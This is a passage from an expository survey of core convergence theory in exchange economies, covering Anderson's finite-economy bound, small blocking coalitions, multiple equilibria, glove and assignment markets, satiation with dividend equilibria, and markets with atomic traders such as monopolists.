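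Although the exceptional economies have measure zero, an economy close to one of them also converges slowly until there are enough traders for the difference to matter. In this example, however, traders are close to taking prices as given even when convergence is slow. With $\beta = 1.5$, the share $t = 0.4$ stays in the core up to 13 traders of each type. At the rate at which they actually trade, an A would choose about 0.41 units of good 1 and 0.39 of good 2 instead of 0.4 of each. With $\beta = 1.1$, the same share stays in the core until there are almost five million traders of each type, and the bundle an A would choose differs from the actual one by less than a ten-millionth of a unit. The core stays wide because a wide range of prices almost clears the market, although only one of them is an exact equilibrium.

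### A bound for any finite economy

The most practical result avoids all these conditions. Anderson (1978), in *An Elementary Core Equivalence Theorem*, gave a bound that applies to a single finite economy, without replicas, smooth or convex preferences, or regularity. Traders only need to prefer more of everything. Let $N$ be the number of traders, $\ell$ the number of goods, and $w$ the largest amount of any one good that any trader owns. Then for every core allocation $x$ there are prices $p$ such that

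$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^N |p \cdot x_i - p \cdot \omega_i| \le \frac{2\ell w}{N}.$$

So the average budget gap is small if there are many more traders than goods and nobody owns too much. At the same prices, bundles that traders would prefer can cost less than their endowments by at most $\ell w/N$ on average.

The proof resembles Debreu and Scarf's, but it adds up trades instead of averaging them. For each trader $i$, let $B_i$ be the set of net trades that would make $i$ better off than under $x$, together with zero, which stands for staying out of the coalition. Let $B$ be the set of all sums with one element from each $B_i$. If some sum were negative in every good, the traders with nonzero trades could carry them out and have goods left over to share, so they would block $x$. Since $x$ is in the core, $B$ contains no such point.

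To find prices we need a convex set, but $B$ is not convex even when preferences are, because a trader is either in the coalition or out of it. The *Shapley–Folkman theorem* implies that any point in the convex hull of $B$ is a sum of trades in which at most $\ell$ traders need an average of elements from their set $B_i$, while all the others use an actual element. This bound depends on the number of goods and does not grow with the number of traders.

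If the convex hull contained a point below $-\ell w$ in every good, we could remove the awkward traders from the coalition. Each of them contributes at most their endowment, so the coalition would lose at most $\ell w$ of each good, and its total would still be negative in every good. But that total would be in $B$, which is impossible. A hyperplane therefore separates the convex hull from all points below $-\ell w$, and it gives prices at which every sum in $B$ is worth at least $-\ell w$.

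This applies to the traders whose bundles are worth less than their endowments, because bundles slightly better than theirs belong to the sets $B_i$. Together these traders therefore underspend by at most $\ell w$. Since the allocation balances overall, the other traders overspend by the same amount, so the two amounts add up to at most $2\ell w$, which is the bound.

In the square-root example, $\ell = 2$, $w = 1$ and $N = 2n$, so the bound on the average gap is $2/n$. With 100 traders of each type, this is 0.02, or 4 percent of the value of an endowment. The actual gap at equal prices is at most about 0.00125, so the bound is at least about sixteen times as large, which is reasonable for a theorem with so few assumptions.

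The bound can also be useless with a thousand traders per good if each trader owns only one good. Suppose a million traders deal in 1,000 goods, and each owns $w$ units of a single good. The bound is then $0.002w$. If all goods have the same price, that price is 0.001, and a trader's endowment is worth only $0.001w$. The bound would therefore allow an average gap twice as large as the traders' wealth.

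The bound also applies only to the average gap, so a few traders may have large gaps if the rest have tiny ones. It measures each gap in money, so when indifference curves are nearly flat, a bundle can be far from what the trader would demand even though switching would save almost nothing. Anderson's 1981 theorem added a uniform convexity condition, which excludes such flat stretches.

Anderson (2010), in *Core allocations and small income transfers*, showed that core allocations are close to equilibria in another sense. For any core allocation, small income transfers lead to an equilibrium that most traders find exactly as good as the core allocation. In the square-root example with $t = 0.49$, a transfer of 0.01 from each A to a B makes the allocation itself an equilibrium at equal prices. Whether the allocation is also close to an equilibrium without transfers depends on regularity, because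 that determines how sensitive the equilibria are to income.

### How many traders it takes to block

The core allows coalitions of any size, but the largest ones are implausible. In a replica with a million traders of each type, the coalition that sets the limit of the core has 1,999,999 members. If core convergence depended on coalitions that large, it would have little relevance to real bargaining.

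In the square-root example, much smaller coalitions can block almost every allocation that larger ones can. At $t = 0.49$, a blocking coalition needs more A's than B's, but the ratio must be below $(0.51/0.49)^2 \approx 1.0833$. Thirteen A's and twelve B's are just over this limit. They already have a total utility of 12.49 and could reach only 12.489996 on their own. Fourteen A's and thirteen B's have 13.49 and could reach 13.4907, so these 27 traders can block, and no smaller coalition can.

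More generally, let $t = 1/2 - \delta$. A coalition of $b+1$ A's and $b$ B's can block if

$$1 + \frac{1}{b} < \left(\frac{1/2 + \delta}{1/2 - \delta}\right)^2 \approx 1 + 8\delta,$$

which means that $b$ must be greater than about $1/(8\delta)$. The whole coalition then has roughly $1/(4\delta)$ members. This number does not depend on the size of the economy, which only has to be large enough to contain the coalition. Conversely, if no more than three people can ever act together, every share from 0.414 to 0.586 is safe from blocking even in a market of a billion traders.

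Three short papers from 1972, by David Schmeidler, Birgit Grodal and Karl Vind, studied the size of blocking coalitions in a continuum of traders, measured as a share of the population. Schmeidler showed that if some coalition can block an allocation, then arbitrarily small ones can too. By Lyapunov's theorem, a blocking coalition $S$ contains a group with, say, a thousandth of its members and a thousandth of its total net trade in every good. Since that total is zero, the smaller group's net trade is also zero, and it can carry out its part of the plan alone. Grodal added that the coalition can consist of finitely many small groups of similar traders. Vind showed that blocking coalitions also exist in every larger size short of the whole population. In the square-root example with $t = 0.49$, all the A's and 99 percent of the B's can block, and so can a millionth of the traders in the right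 proportions.

A millionth of a continuum is still infinitely many people, so these results don't give the number of traders a blocking coalition needs. Andreu Mas-Colell gave a finite answer in 1979. *The Edgeworth Conjecture with Small Coalitions and Approximate Equilibria in Large Economies* (Barman and Echenique, 2019) describes his theorem as building on Anderson's techniques and limiting the size of the coalitions needed to make the average budget gap small. The theorem requires only weak assumptions and no replicas. But one trader's gap can be large even when the average is small, and the more traders there are, the larger this gap can be. Using the theorem to guarantee a small gap for every trader therefore requires coalitions that grow with the economy.

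Barman and Echenique obtain an individual guarantee with coalitions of a fixed size, at the price of returning to replicas. They define the *$\kappa$-core* as the set of allocations that no coalition of at most $\kappa$ traders can block. An allocation is an *$\varepsilon$-Walrasian equilibrium* if there are prices, adding up to 1, such that for every trader $i$

$$|p \cdot x_i - p \cdot \omega_i| \le \varepsilon, \quad \text{and} \quad y \succ_i x_i \text{ implies } p \cdot y > p \cdot \omega_i - \frac{\varepsilon}{h},$$

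where $h$ is the number of types. Utilities are scaled to lie between 0 and 1 on the allocations of the original economy. They must increase with every good, be continuously differentiable, and change by at most $\lambda$ times any change in the bundle. They must also be *$\alpha$-strongly concave*, which means that

$$u(y) \le u(x) + \nabla u(x) \cdot (y - x) - \frac{\alpha}{2}\|y - x\|^2$$

over a large enough region around the endowments. The last term forces the utility function to bend by at least a fixed amount everywhere in that region. The theorem states that every allocation in the $\kappa$-core of the $n$th replica is an $\varepsilon$-Walrasian equilibrium if $n$ is at least $\kappa$ and

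$$\kappa \ge \frac{16h\,(h + \lambda \ell \varepsilon)}{\alpha \varepsilon^2}.$$

The right-hand side contains the number of goods, the number of types and the desired accuracy, but not the number of traders.

The proof changes one step of Debreu and Scarf's. They found a weighted average of attractive trades equal to zero, and needed enough copies of each trader to match the weights. Barman and Echenique suppose that some weighted average equals $-\varepsilon/h$ in every good. They look for a coalition of $k$ traders whose plain average is close enough to this point to be negative in every good, so that the coalition has goods to spare and can block. An approximate version of Carathéodory's theorem guarantees that such a coalition exists. To see why, suppose $k$ trades are drawn at random, with probabilities equal to the weights. If the trades have length at most $\gamma$, their average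 is typically about $\gamma/\sqrt{k}$ from the target. A $k$ of order $\gamma^2 h^2/\varepsilon^2$ is enough to bring it within $\varepsilon/h$, which explains the square in the bound. Strong concavity limits $\gamma$ by making very large trades unnecessary.

Even smaller blocking coalitions are enough to ensure equal treatment. Barman and Echenique point out that Debreu and Scarf's proof uses only coalitions of $h$ people, one trader of each type.

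The bound is far too large to be a practical estimate. With two types and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it is more than $640{,}000/\alpha$ traders. The square-root example falls outside the theorem because doubling both goods doubles utility, which strong concavity does not allow. But in that example, coalitions of five are enough to reach the same standard of accuracy. They block all shares except those between 0.449 and 0.551, and at the traders' actual rate of exchange, nobody in this range could save more than 0.003.

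Barman and Echenique use the same mathematics to give an algorithm that decides whether an allocation is an $\varepsilon$-Walrasian equilibrium and, if it is, finds suitable prices. A policymaker could use it to check whether markets can bring about a certain allocation without taxes or subsidies to adjust people's incomes. The running time is polynomial in the size of the problem, even if all the consumers are different. The algorithm tests whether the point with $-\varepsilon/h$ in every good lies in the convex hull of the attractive trades. If it does not, a hyperplane that separates the point from the hull gives the prices. A version of the algorithm can also efficiently check a proposed outcome when utilities are piecewise-linear and concave, although finding an equilibrium in that case is known to be computationally hard and no efficient method is known.

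Small coalitions make blocking more plausible, but the gains can be so small that people may not bother. The 27 traders who block $t = 0.49$ share a surplus of 0.0007, or less than 0.00003 each. Larger coalitions do somewhat better, and the best proportions are 51 A's to 49 B's, which give each member 0.0001. For $t = 1/2 - \delta$, the highest possible gain per member is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{4} + \delta^2} - \tfrac{1}{2} \approx \delta^2,$$

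and adding traders to the market does not raise it.

In *Large Games Fair and Stable Outcomes*, Wooders and Zame (1987) use a version of the core made up of nearly stable outcomes. An outcome is nearly stable if it is efficient, nobody would do better alone, and no coalition can improve on it by more than a fixed amount per member. In sufficiently large games where many players have similar attributes, the Shapley value is nearly stable. In exchange economies with money, nearly stable outcomes are approximately competitive.

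How close the approximation is depends on the fixed amount. If joining a coalition in the square-root example lowers each member's utility by 0.01, or 2 percent of their equilibrium utility, no coalition is worth forming against any share between 0.4 and 0.6. A fifth of the original bargaining range therefore remains, however many traders there are.

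## What the limit leaves undetermined

The square-root example has only one competitive equilibrium, so large numbers of traders fix the terms of trade. Other economies have several equilibria, or an interval of them. Every equilibrium stays in the core of every replica, so adding traders can never determine which equilibrium the economy will reach.

### Several equilibria

Suppose each A owns 5 units of good 1, each B owns 5 units of good 2, and their utilities are

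$$u_A(x, y) = x + 10(1 - e^{-y}), \qquad u_B(x, y) = y + 10(1 - e^{-x}).$$

Let a unit of good 2 cost $p$ units of good 1. An A buys good 2 until its marginal utility, $10e^{-y}$, has fallen to $p$, which happens at $\ln(10/p)$ units. By the same reasoning, a B buys $\ln(10p)$ units of good 1. The market clears if each A pays as much of good 1 as each B buys:

$$p \ln(10/p) = \ln(10p).$$

One solution is $p = 1$, but there are two others.

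| Price of good 2 | Each A gives | Each A receives | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.255 | 0.93 of good 1 | 3.67 of good 2 | 13.8 | 7.4 |
| 1 | 2.30 of good 1 | 2.30 of good 2 | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| 3.93 | 3.67 of good 1 | 0.93 of good 2 | 7.4 | 13.8 |

When good 2 becomes more expensive, the A's want less of it, but the B's don't need to sell as much of it to pay for their good 1. Near $p = 1$ the second effect is stronger, so a higher price worsens the shortage of good 2, and the price has to move a long way before supply equals demand again.

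In a large replica of this economy, every core allocation is close to one of the three equilibria, so competition leaves very little room for bargaining around each of them. But the threat of leaving for other partners does not determine which of the three occurs, even though the A's get almost twice as much utility in one as in another and the B's rank the three in the opposite order.

*An Example of a Trading Economy With Three Competitive Equilibria* (Shapley and Shubik, 1977) gives a numerical example of a smooth economy with three competitive equilibria. *Simple Economies with Multiple Equilibria* (Bergstrom, Shimomura and Yamato) generalizes the example and gives simple methods for constructing economies in which every price in a chosen set is an equilibrium.

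### Finitely many, almost always

Economists would like a model to have exactly one equilibrium, but they have proved uniqueness only under strong assumptions. In *Economies with a finite set of equilibria* (1970), Debreu proved a weaker result: when demand is smooth, an economy has finitely many equilibria unless its endowments belong to a closed set of measure zero. Because this set is closed, it cannot come arbitrarily close to every economy, as some sets of measure zero do.

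Exceptions are easy to construct, even with two traders and two goods. Suppose each type A trader owns 4 units of good 1 and has utility $x - 1/y$, while each type B trader owns 4 units of good 2 and has utility $y - 1/x$. When the price of good 2 is $p$ units of good 1, each A buys $1/\sqrt{p}$ units of good 2 for $\sqrt{p}$ units of good 1. Each B wants to buy exactly $\sqrt{p}$ units of good 1, so the market clears at every price from 1/16 to 16. The A's end with utility $4 - 2\sqrt{p}$ and the B's with $4 - 2/\sqrt{p}$. At $p = 1$ both get 2, and at $p = 4$ the A's get 0 and the B's get 3. All these outcomes are in the core, however many traders there are.

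A small change in the endowments eliminates the interval and leaves a single equilibrium price. If each A also owns 0.1 units of good 2 and each B also owns 0.2 units of good 1, that price is 2, and the utilities are 1.37 for an A and 2.69 for a B. If each A has the 0.2 units and each B the 0.1, the price is 1/2 and the utilities are reversed. Which side does better therefore depends on a difference of 0.1 units in each agent's endowment.

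Castro and Gothen (2025), in *Walrasian equilibria are almost always finite in number*, strengthen Debreu's result. They describe an economy by its excess demand function and show that the economies with finitely many equilibria form an open and dense set. The same holds within the set of critical economies, which Debreu's theorem does not cover. Castro and Gothen regard this as the best possible result, since economies with infinitely many equilibria exist.

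None of this limits how many equilibria there are or how far apart they are. Castro and Gothen also extend a theorem of Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Debreu. Under that theorem, almost any smooth function that satisfies a few basic conditions is the excess demand of some economy of rational consumers. So proving that an economy has only one equilibrium requires knowing something specific about its traders.

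### The glove market

Suppose $n$ people own one left glove each and $n$ others own one right glove each. A pair is worth 1, a single glove is worth nothing, and people can pay one another in money. In this *glove market*, a coalition with $a$ left gloves and $b$ right gloves can make $\min\{a, b\}$ pairs. In *The core and the bargaining set in glove-market games*, Apartsin and Holzman (2003) study a version with any number of goods, where a coalition is worth the smallest total it owns of any one good.

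Coalitions of traders with utility $\min\{x, y\}$ could reach the same totals, so adding traders again leaves the whole bargaining range open. Every left owner gets $\lambda$ and every right owner gets $1 - \lambda$, and no coalition can block this division for any $\lambda$ from 0 to 1, whether there is one pair of traders or a million. Each $\lambda$ is also a market price for a left glove. If right gloves cost $1 - \lambda$, a left owner gains $\lambda$ either by selling the glove or by buying a right one, so supply can equal demand.

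If one more left owner joins, the others can make all $n$ pairs without any given left owner, so no left owner can get anything in the core. The price of a left glove falls to zero and each right owner gets 1. One extra left glove has this effect even when there are a million right gloves. In the square-root example, by contrast, adding one A to a hundred A's and a hundred B's lowers an A's equilibrium utility only from 0.5 to about 0.4975.

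The incentives behind the collapse are very small if the left owners share the loss. If they pool their income, each of the $n+1$ left owners gets $n/(2(n+1))$, slightly less than one half, and each right owner gets one half. A left owner and a right owner who left together could gain only $1/(4(n+1))$ each, and no coalition can gain more per member. With a million right gloves, this is about 0.00000025, so even a tiny cost of forming a coalition would keep the arrangement in place. Without pooling, one left owner has an unsold glove and no income. That owner would accept almost any price, so a right owner who now gets one half could gain nearly another half by switching.

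### Indivisible goods

The glove market is a special case of the *assignment game*, in which each trader can deal with at most one trader on the other side and can pay in money. *Credible Nash Bargaining Solution for Bilateral Trading Networks* (2026) recounts that the core payoffs in such a market are exactly the competitive ones, even when there are few traders. But the core may still contain very unequal outcomes. In one of the paper's examples, four agents stand in a line, and each can trade only with a neighbour, for a joint gain of 1. The efficient plan matches the first with the second and the third with the fourth. The core includes both $(0, 1, 0, 1)$ and $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ as payoffs.

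Differences in traders' valuations can narrow the range of possible prices even when adding copies of the existing traders does not. Suppose many sellers have one identical house each, and the buyers' valuations, ranked from highest to lowest, differ from one to the next by at most 0.001. If some buyers trade and others go without, the price must lie between the highest valuation among those who go without and the lowest among those who buy, a range no wider than 0.001. The glove market with equal numbers has no such marginal trader. Everyone strictly prefers trading to not trading at any $\lambda$ strictly between 0 and 1, so a slightly different price doesn't change what anybody does.

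When traders can buy or sell more than one unit, the exact match between core and equilibrium can fail too. Masso and Neme (2014) show that in a generalized assignment game, for any number of replicas, there is a market with a core payoff that is not competitive.

Without money, the core may be empty. Echenique, Goel and Lee (2022) note that exchange of indivisible goods can reproduce the *roommate problem*. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo have to choose who will share a double room. Ann prefers Ben to Cleo, Ben prefers Cleo to Ann, Cleo prefers Ann to Ben, and nobody wants to live alone. If Ann and Ben pair up, Ben will leave for Cleo. Cleo will then leave Ben for Ann, and Ann will leave Cleo for Ben. Echenique and colleagues look for conditions that rule out such cycles and guarantee a core allocation.

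### Traders who have enough

Debreu and Scarf assumed that people always want more of something. If a trader is *satiated*, meaning that no available bundle would be better, they may leave part of their budget unspent. The proof then fails at the step that requires everyone's bundle to be worth at least as much as their endowment.

*Stronger core results with multidimensional prices* uses an example from Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser, which we can picture as assigning appointments. Ann, Ben and Cleo each need one of three slots, one in the morning and two in the afternoon. Ann and Ben get utility 2 from the morning and 1 from the afternoon. Cleo gets 1 from the afternoon and 0 from the morning. Each person starts with a one-third chance of the morning slot and a two-thirds chance of an afternoon slot, and they can trade these chances.

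In equilibrium, Cleo should have an afternoon slot for certain, and Ann and Ben, who have equal incomes, should each have half a chance of the morning. But Ann and Ben cannot afford this if the morning costs more than the afternoon, and Cleo cannot if the afternoon costs more. At equal prices, Ann and Ben would each buy the whole morning slot. So there is no competitive equilibrium.

With a price of 2 for the morning and 0 for the afternoon, each endowment is worth 2/3. Cleo needs to spend nothing, while Ann and Ben need 1 each. The budgets work if Cleo's unspent 2/3 goes to Ann and Ben in equal parts. This is a *dividend equilibrium*, which Aumann and Jacques Drèze defined in 1986. In the notation of Murakami and Urai (2016), in *Replica Core Limit Theorem for Economy with Satiation*, each trader gets a best bundle among those with

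$$p \cdot x_i \le p \cdot \omega_i + d_i, \qquad d_i \ge 0.$$

The ordinary core handles this case badly. If every member of a blocking coalition has to gain, Cleo can never join one, because she already has what she wants. Ann and Ben each get a utility of 4/3 from their own endowments, so no coalition can block an allocation that gives both of them at least this much and guarantees Cleo an afternoon slot. Ann's chance of the morning can therefore be anything from 1/3 to 2/3 in every replica, with Ben getting the rest. If a coalition may instead include members who neither gain nor lose, Ann could get 5/3 by leaving with Cleo, and so could Ben. Since Ann and Ben can have at most 3 between them, at least one of them always gets less than 5/3 and can block the allocation with Cleo, so the core is empty.

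Konovalov (2005), in *The core of an economy with satiation*, introduced a different notion of blocking. In a *rejecting* coalition, some members take back their endowments and must all gain, while the others bring the bundles that the proposed allocation gives them and must not lose. The *rejective core* is the set of allocations that no such coalition can reject. For example, suppose a proposed allocation gives Ann half a unit each of goods 3 and 4, which she likes equally. Cleo started with the same bundle but would rather have a whole unit of good 3 than either that bundle or what the allocation gives her. Cleo can take back her endowment and swap her good 4 for Ann's good 3. Ann is no worse off, and she can take part even if she originally owned no good 3.

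Konovalov proved that in a large economy, the allocations that survive this test are the dividend equilibria. Murakami and Urai obtained the result for replicas by mixing $m$ copies of the traders who start from their endowments with $n$ copies who start from the proposed allocation. An allocation is a dividend equilibrium if and only if no coalition can block it for any $m \ge 1$ and $n \ge 0$. In their proof, they measure the trades people would like from both starting points. At the resulting prices, an unsatiated trader's bundle is worth at least as much as the endowment, and the difference is the dividend.

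This restores the match between stability and prices, but it doesn't determine who should get the dividends. In the appointment example, the rejective core still allows Ann's chance of getting the morning appointment to range from 1/3 to 2/3. Ann and Ben are identical, but one of them can receive all of Cleo's surplus.

### Prices in several currencies

Dividend equilibria don't always exist either. *Stronger core results with multidimensional prices* gives an example in which Ann and Ben each own half a unit of good 1 and half a unit of good 2, and Cleo owns one unit of good 3. Again nobody can use more than one unit in total. Ann and Ben both get utility 2 from good 1 and 1 from good 2. Ann has no use for good 3, Ben likes it slightly better than good 2, and Cleo wants only good 2.

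No ordinary prices support the obvious trade, in which Ben swaps half a unit of good 2 for half a unit of Cleo's good 3. Good 1 must cost more than good 2, or Ann and Ben would both want a whole unit of good 1. Good 2 must cost more than good 3, or Cleo would buy a whole unit of good 2 and leave none for Ann. Ben would then have money left after the swap and would spend it on more of good 1, which nobody is willing to sell. Dividends do not help, because nobody is satiated, so there is no surplus to hand out.

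The solution is to use two currencies, the first infinitely more valuable than the second. Good 1 has a price only in the first currency, good 2 has a price only in the second, and good 3 is free. Ben's savings are in the second currency, which cannot buy any of good 1, and they can go to Cleo as a dividend to pay for half a unit of good 2. The general version, which uses as many currencies as necessary, is called a *lexicographic dividend equilibrium*.

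The paper proves that such an equilibrium exists in every one-sided matching market with endowments, where, as in these two markets, people trade chances of getting at most one good each. It also proves a limit theorem, that the allocations that treat copies equally and stay in the rejective core of every replica are exactly the lexicographic dividend equilibria in which nobody could find an equally good bundle for less. The proof applies Debreu and Scarf's argument repeatedly. A hyperplane gives prices to some of the goods, and the same step is then applied, with a less valuable currency, to the goods whose price is still zero.

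The theorem requires neither insatiability nor positive endowments, which is a real advance on Debreu and Scarf, but only for this class of markets.

### Fairness

Hylland and Zeckhauser's solution for matching markets gave everyone an equal budget of artificial money, which makes sense when people own the goods in common. The core instead starts from what each person owns, and core convergence makes the outcome depend more strictly on that ownership. In the square-root example with two traders of each type, a share of $t = 0.9$ for the A's is outside the core. But if each A starts with 0.9 units of both goods and each B starts with 0.1, no one can gain from trade, and this unequal allocation is the entire core however large the economy is.

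An agent can contribute to the gains from trade and still earn nothing. *Decentralized Trading Networks* (Finster, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) studies markets where pairs of agents make contracts and pay in money. In the paper, an agent is *essential* if every efficient set of trades involves that agent or, equivalently, if the total gains would fall if the agent left. The paper proves that inessential agents get zero in every core outcome, provided that trades are substitutes in a suitable sense. For example, if a seller and a buyer can gain 3 by trading through either of two equally good intermediaries, both intermediaries get nothing, even though the trade could not happen without one of them.

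Essential agents can get nothing as well. Finster and colleagues give an example with two sellers and two buyers, where the following coalitions matter.

| Coalition | Total gains |
|---|---|
| All four agents | 15 |
| Everyone except seller 1 | 12 |
| Everyone except seller 2 | 8 |
| Everyone except buyer 1 | 10 |
| Everyone except buyer 2 | 14 |
| Seller 1 and buyer 1 | 8 |
| Seller 2 and buyer 1 | 12 |

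In the core, nobody can get more than the others would lose without them, which limits seller 1 to 3, seller 2 to 7, buyer 1 to 5 and buyer 2 to 1. Seller 1 and buyer 1 must get at least 8 between them, so they get exactly 3 and 5. Seller 2 and buyer 1 must get at least 12, so seller 2 gets exactly 7. These payoffs already add up to the full 15, which leaves nothing for buyer 2. Market prices can't give buyer 2 anything either, because every competitive equilibrium gives a core outcome. If buyer 2 therefore stays away, the others lose 1. Finster and colleagues show that this cannot happen with three or fewer essential agents, because a nonempty core then always contains an outcome that gives each of them something.

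They also consider taxing everyone's gains at a single rate and dividing the revenue equally. Any equilibrium of the untaxed market remains an equilibrium, because it already makes the total gain as large as possible. With a tax of 20 percent, the payoffs in the example become 3.15, 6.35, 4.75 and 0.75. Seller 2 and buyer 1 then get 11.1 together but could make 12 by trading only with each other, so the scheme lasts only if they cannot escape the tax by leaving.

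## Large traders

The mixed market that Aumann proposed for cases like General Motors has a continuum of small traders and one or more *atoms*, traders who each make up a positive share of the market. Shitovitz (1973) showed in *Oligopoly in Markets with a Continuum of Traders* that with one atom, the core can leave a wide bargaining range however small the other traders are, but that, surprisingly, it leaves none when there are two identical atoms.

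An atom is a set $A$ with $\mu(A) > 0$ such that every measurable $B \subset A$ has $\mu(B) = \mu(A)$ or $\mu(B) = 0$. It represents a single trader with one endowment and one set of preferences. Half of the small traders of some type can join a coalition without the other half, but an atom either joins with everything it owns or stays out. This restriction doesn't apply to fuzzy coalitions, in which any trader can participate at a fractional rate, such as one half.

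### One seller

In the square-root example, let one atom own the entire one-unit supply of good 1. The small traders form an interval of length 1, and each owns one unit of good 2. Suppose the atom gets a share $T$ of each good and the small traders divide the rest equally.

A coalition without the atom has none of good 1, so its members can only get zero utility. The atom and a fraction $s$ of the small traders can reach a total utility of $\sqrt{s}$, and they already have $T + s(1-T)$. The difference is

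$$T + s(1-T) - \sqrt{s} \;=\; (1 - \sqrt{s})\left(T - (1-T)\sqrt{s}\right).$$

With $s$ below 1, this is negative only if $T/(1-T) < \sqrt{s}$, which requires $T < 1/2$. The core therefore contains every $T$ from 1/2, the competitive outcome, to 1, where the atom takes everything. At $T = 0.4$, for example, the atom can block by leaving with 90 percent of the small traders. At $T = 0.6$, the small traders would like to deal with only part of the atom, but they cannot.

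The small traders need not get equal amounts, either. Without a group of length $r$, the others can still reach $\sqrt{1-r}$, so in the core the group can have at most $1 - \sqrt{1-r}$, which is about $r/2$ when $r$ is small. So almost no small trader can have more than 1/2, but some can get nothing. For example, one core allocation gives half of the small traders 1/2 each, the other half nothing, and the atom 3/4.

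Shitovitz found that the upper limit holds generally. For every core allocation $x$ of a market with atoms, there are prices $p$ at which nobody would rather have another bundle of the same cost as their own, and

$$p \cdot x(t) \le p \cdot \omega(t) \quad \text{for almost every small trader } t.$$

Small traders can never "gain money", as Shitovitz puts it, and whatever they lose goes to the atoms. The other traders can always exclude a few small traders while barely changing the balance of goods, so they have no reason to keep any who take out more than they bring in. Small traders cannot make the same threat against an atom they cannot do without. Shitovitz also gave conditions under which small traders don't lose money, and Schmeidler, Drèze and colleagues (1972) looked for conditions under which the small traders' part of an allocation is competitive, whatever the atoms get.

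### Two sellers

Now split the atom into two equal ones, each with half a unit of good 1. One of them and a fraction $s$ of the small traders can reach $\sqrt{s/2}$. If the sellers together hold a share $T$ above one half, this coalition can block when

$$1 < 2s < \left(\frac{T}{1-T}\right)^2.$$

At $T = 0.6$, one atom and 60 percent of the small traders together have $0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.54$ but could reach $\sqrt{0.3} \approx 0.548$ on their own. For any $T$ above one half, some $s$ slightly above one half satisfies the condition. Values of $T$ below one half fail for the same reason as before, so the core shrinks to $T = 1/2$. If one atom is worse off than the other, it is only easier to find an atom willing to leave.

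Shitovitz proved that the core equals the set of competitive allocations whenever there are at least two atoms and they are all of the same type. They may differ in size, provided that their endowments differ in the same proportion. HET Website's *Atoms Revisited* gives a short proof, due to Joseph Greenberg and Shitovitz, which uses Aumann's theorem for a continuum of traders:

1. Replace each atom with a continuum of small pieces that have its preferences and a proportional part of its endowment. Let each piece receive the corresponding part of the atom's bundle.
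2. If the original allocation isn't competitive, neither is the new one, so by Aumann's theorem some coalition of pieces and small traders can block it.
3. By Vind's theorem on the size of blocking coalitions, there is also a blocking coalition larger than the whole population of small traders by the size of the worst-off atom. It must contain at least one atom's worth of pieces. Shrink it in proportion until it contains exactly that amount.
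4. Put the worst-off atom in the place of these pieces and give it their average bundle. Each piece preferred its new bundle to what the worst-off atom has, so if the atom's preferences are convex, it prefers the average too. The atom and the small traders in the coalition therefore block the original allocation.

The third step fails if there is only one atom. A coalition of the required size would then be the entire market, and Vind's theorem covers only smaller coalitions. The proof needs convex preferences for the atoms but not for the small traders, because a single atom must itself like the average bundle.

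Michael Farrell had found a similar result for replicas in 1970. According to the HET Website, Farrell kept the number of traders on one side fixed at two or more and let the number on the other side grow without limit. Suppose two A's each own half a unit of good 1 and 100 B's each own 0.01 units of good 2. The A's joint share in the core then lies between 0.4987 and 0.5025. The upper limit comes from a coalition of one A and 51 B's. If a single A owns the whole unit, the lower limit is the same but the upper limit is 1. M. Ali Khan proved in 1976 that Shitovitz's theorem holds approximately in large finite markets, as long as the atoms are not arbitrarily large.

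### Atoms that are not too big

A monopolist can also lose its bargaining power to very small competitors. Suppose the atom owns 0.99 units of good 1 and a continuum of small sellers owns the other 0.01. Any group of small sellers can leave with an equally large group of buyers and reach a total of 1 per pair, so each pair must get at least 1 in the core. By Shitovitz's limit, no small seller or buyer can get more than 1/2 in the core, so each gets exactly 1/2. The atom then gets only the competitive share of what remains.

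Gabszewicz and Mertens (1971), in *An Equivalence Theorem for the Core*, gave a general condition of this kind. For each type $k$ that includes an atom, let $\alpha_k$ be the fraction of the type, by measure, that consists of atoms. As Codognato, Ghosal and Tonin (2014), in *Atomic Cournotian Traders May Be Walrasian*, state the theorem, the core is competitive if

$$\sum_k \alpha_k \le 1,$$

with strict inequality if only one type includes atoms. What counts is the size of an atom relative to others like it, and not relative to the market. A seller with 99 percent of a good passes the test if small traders of the same type own the rest. Two atoms of different types also pass if each makes up half of its type. If each makes up 60 percent, the sum is 1.2 and the theorem doesn't apply, although the core might still be competitive for other reasons.

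Jean Gabszewicz and Jacques Drèze suggested in 1971 that an atom could represent a *syndicate*, a group of small traders who let one representative decide for all of them. Under this reading, the theorem has an odd implication for cartels. A syndicate of all the sellers in the square-root example could get anything from the competitive share to the whole supply of both goods, but a syndicate of 99 percent of them would gain nothing. If the buyers formed a syndicate too, both sides would be atoms and every $T$ from 0 to 1 would be in the core, just as with two individual traders. (A large group of agents whose decisions always match might count as one trader in acausal trade for a similar reason.)

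Werner Hildenbrand, whom HET Website cites, objected that members of a syndicate would all need to have the same preferences and endowments and receive the same bundle, which the idea of a syndicate doesn't guarantee. He also doubted that a single huge trader makes much sense in a model without production or saving, where someone has to consume everything that trader receives.

### Monopolists who do badly

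In the square-root example, the competitive outcome is the worst point in the core for a monopolist. The same is true in Shitovitz's own example, where an atom owns 4 units of one good, small traders each own 4 units of the other, and everyone has utility $\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}$. Everyone gets 2 units of each good in equilibrium, but the core also contains an allocation where the atom gets 3 of each and each small trader gets 1 of each. Shitovitz asked whether a single large trader always does at least as well in the core as in its worst competitive equilibrium.

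Aumann answered no in 1973, with three examples of what he called disadvantageous monopolies. A market with extreme preferences shows how they can arise. A monopolist owns 3 units of good 1 and wants only good 2. There are two types of small traders, B and C. Each type forms an interval of length 1, and every small trader owns 2 units of good 2. The B's want only good 1, and the C's want the two goods in equal amounts, with utility $\min\{x, y\}$.

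| | B's: good 1 | C's: each good | Monopolist: good 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive equilibrium | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Another core allocation | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The only equilibrium has equal prices. The other allocation is worse for the monopolist, but no coalition can block it. Without the monopolist, a coalition has no good 1. A coalition that includes the monopolist loses 2 units of good 2 for each B or C it leaves out, and leaving out a C saves only 1.5 units. So the coalition can't give the monopolist more than 2.5 without giving its C's less than 1.5.

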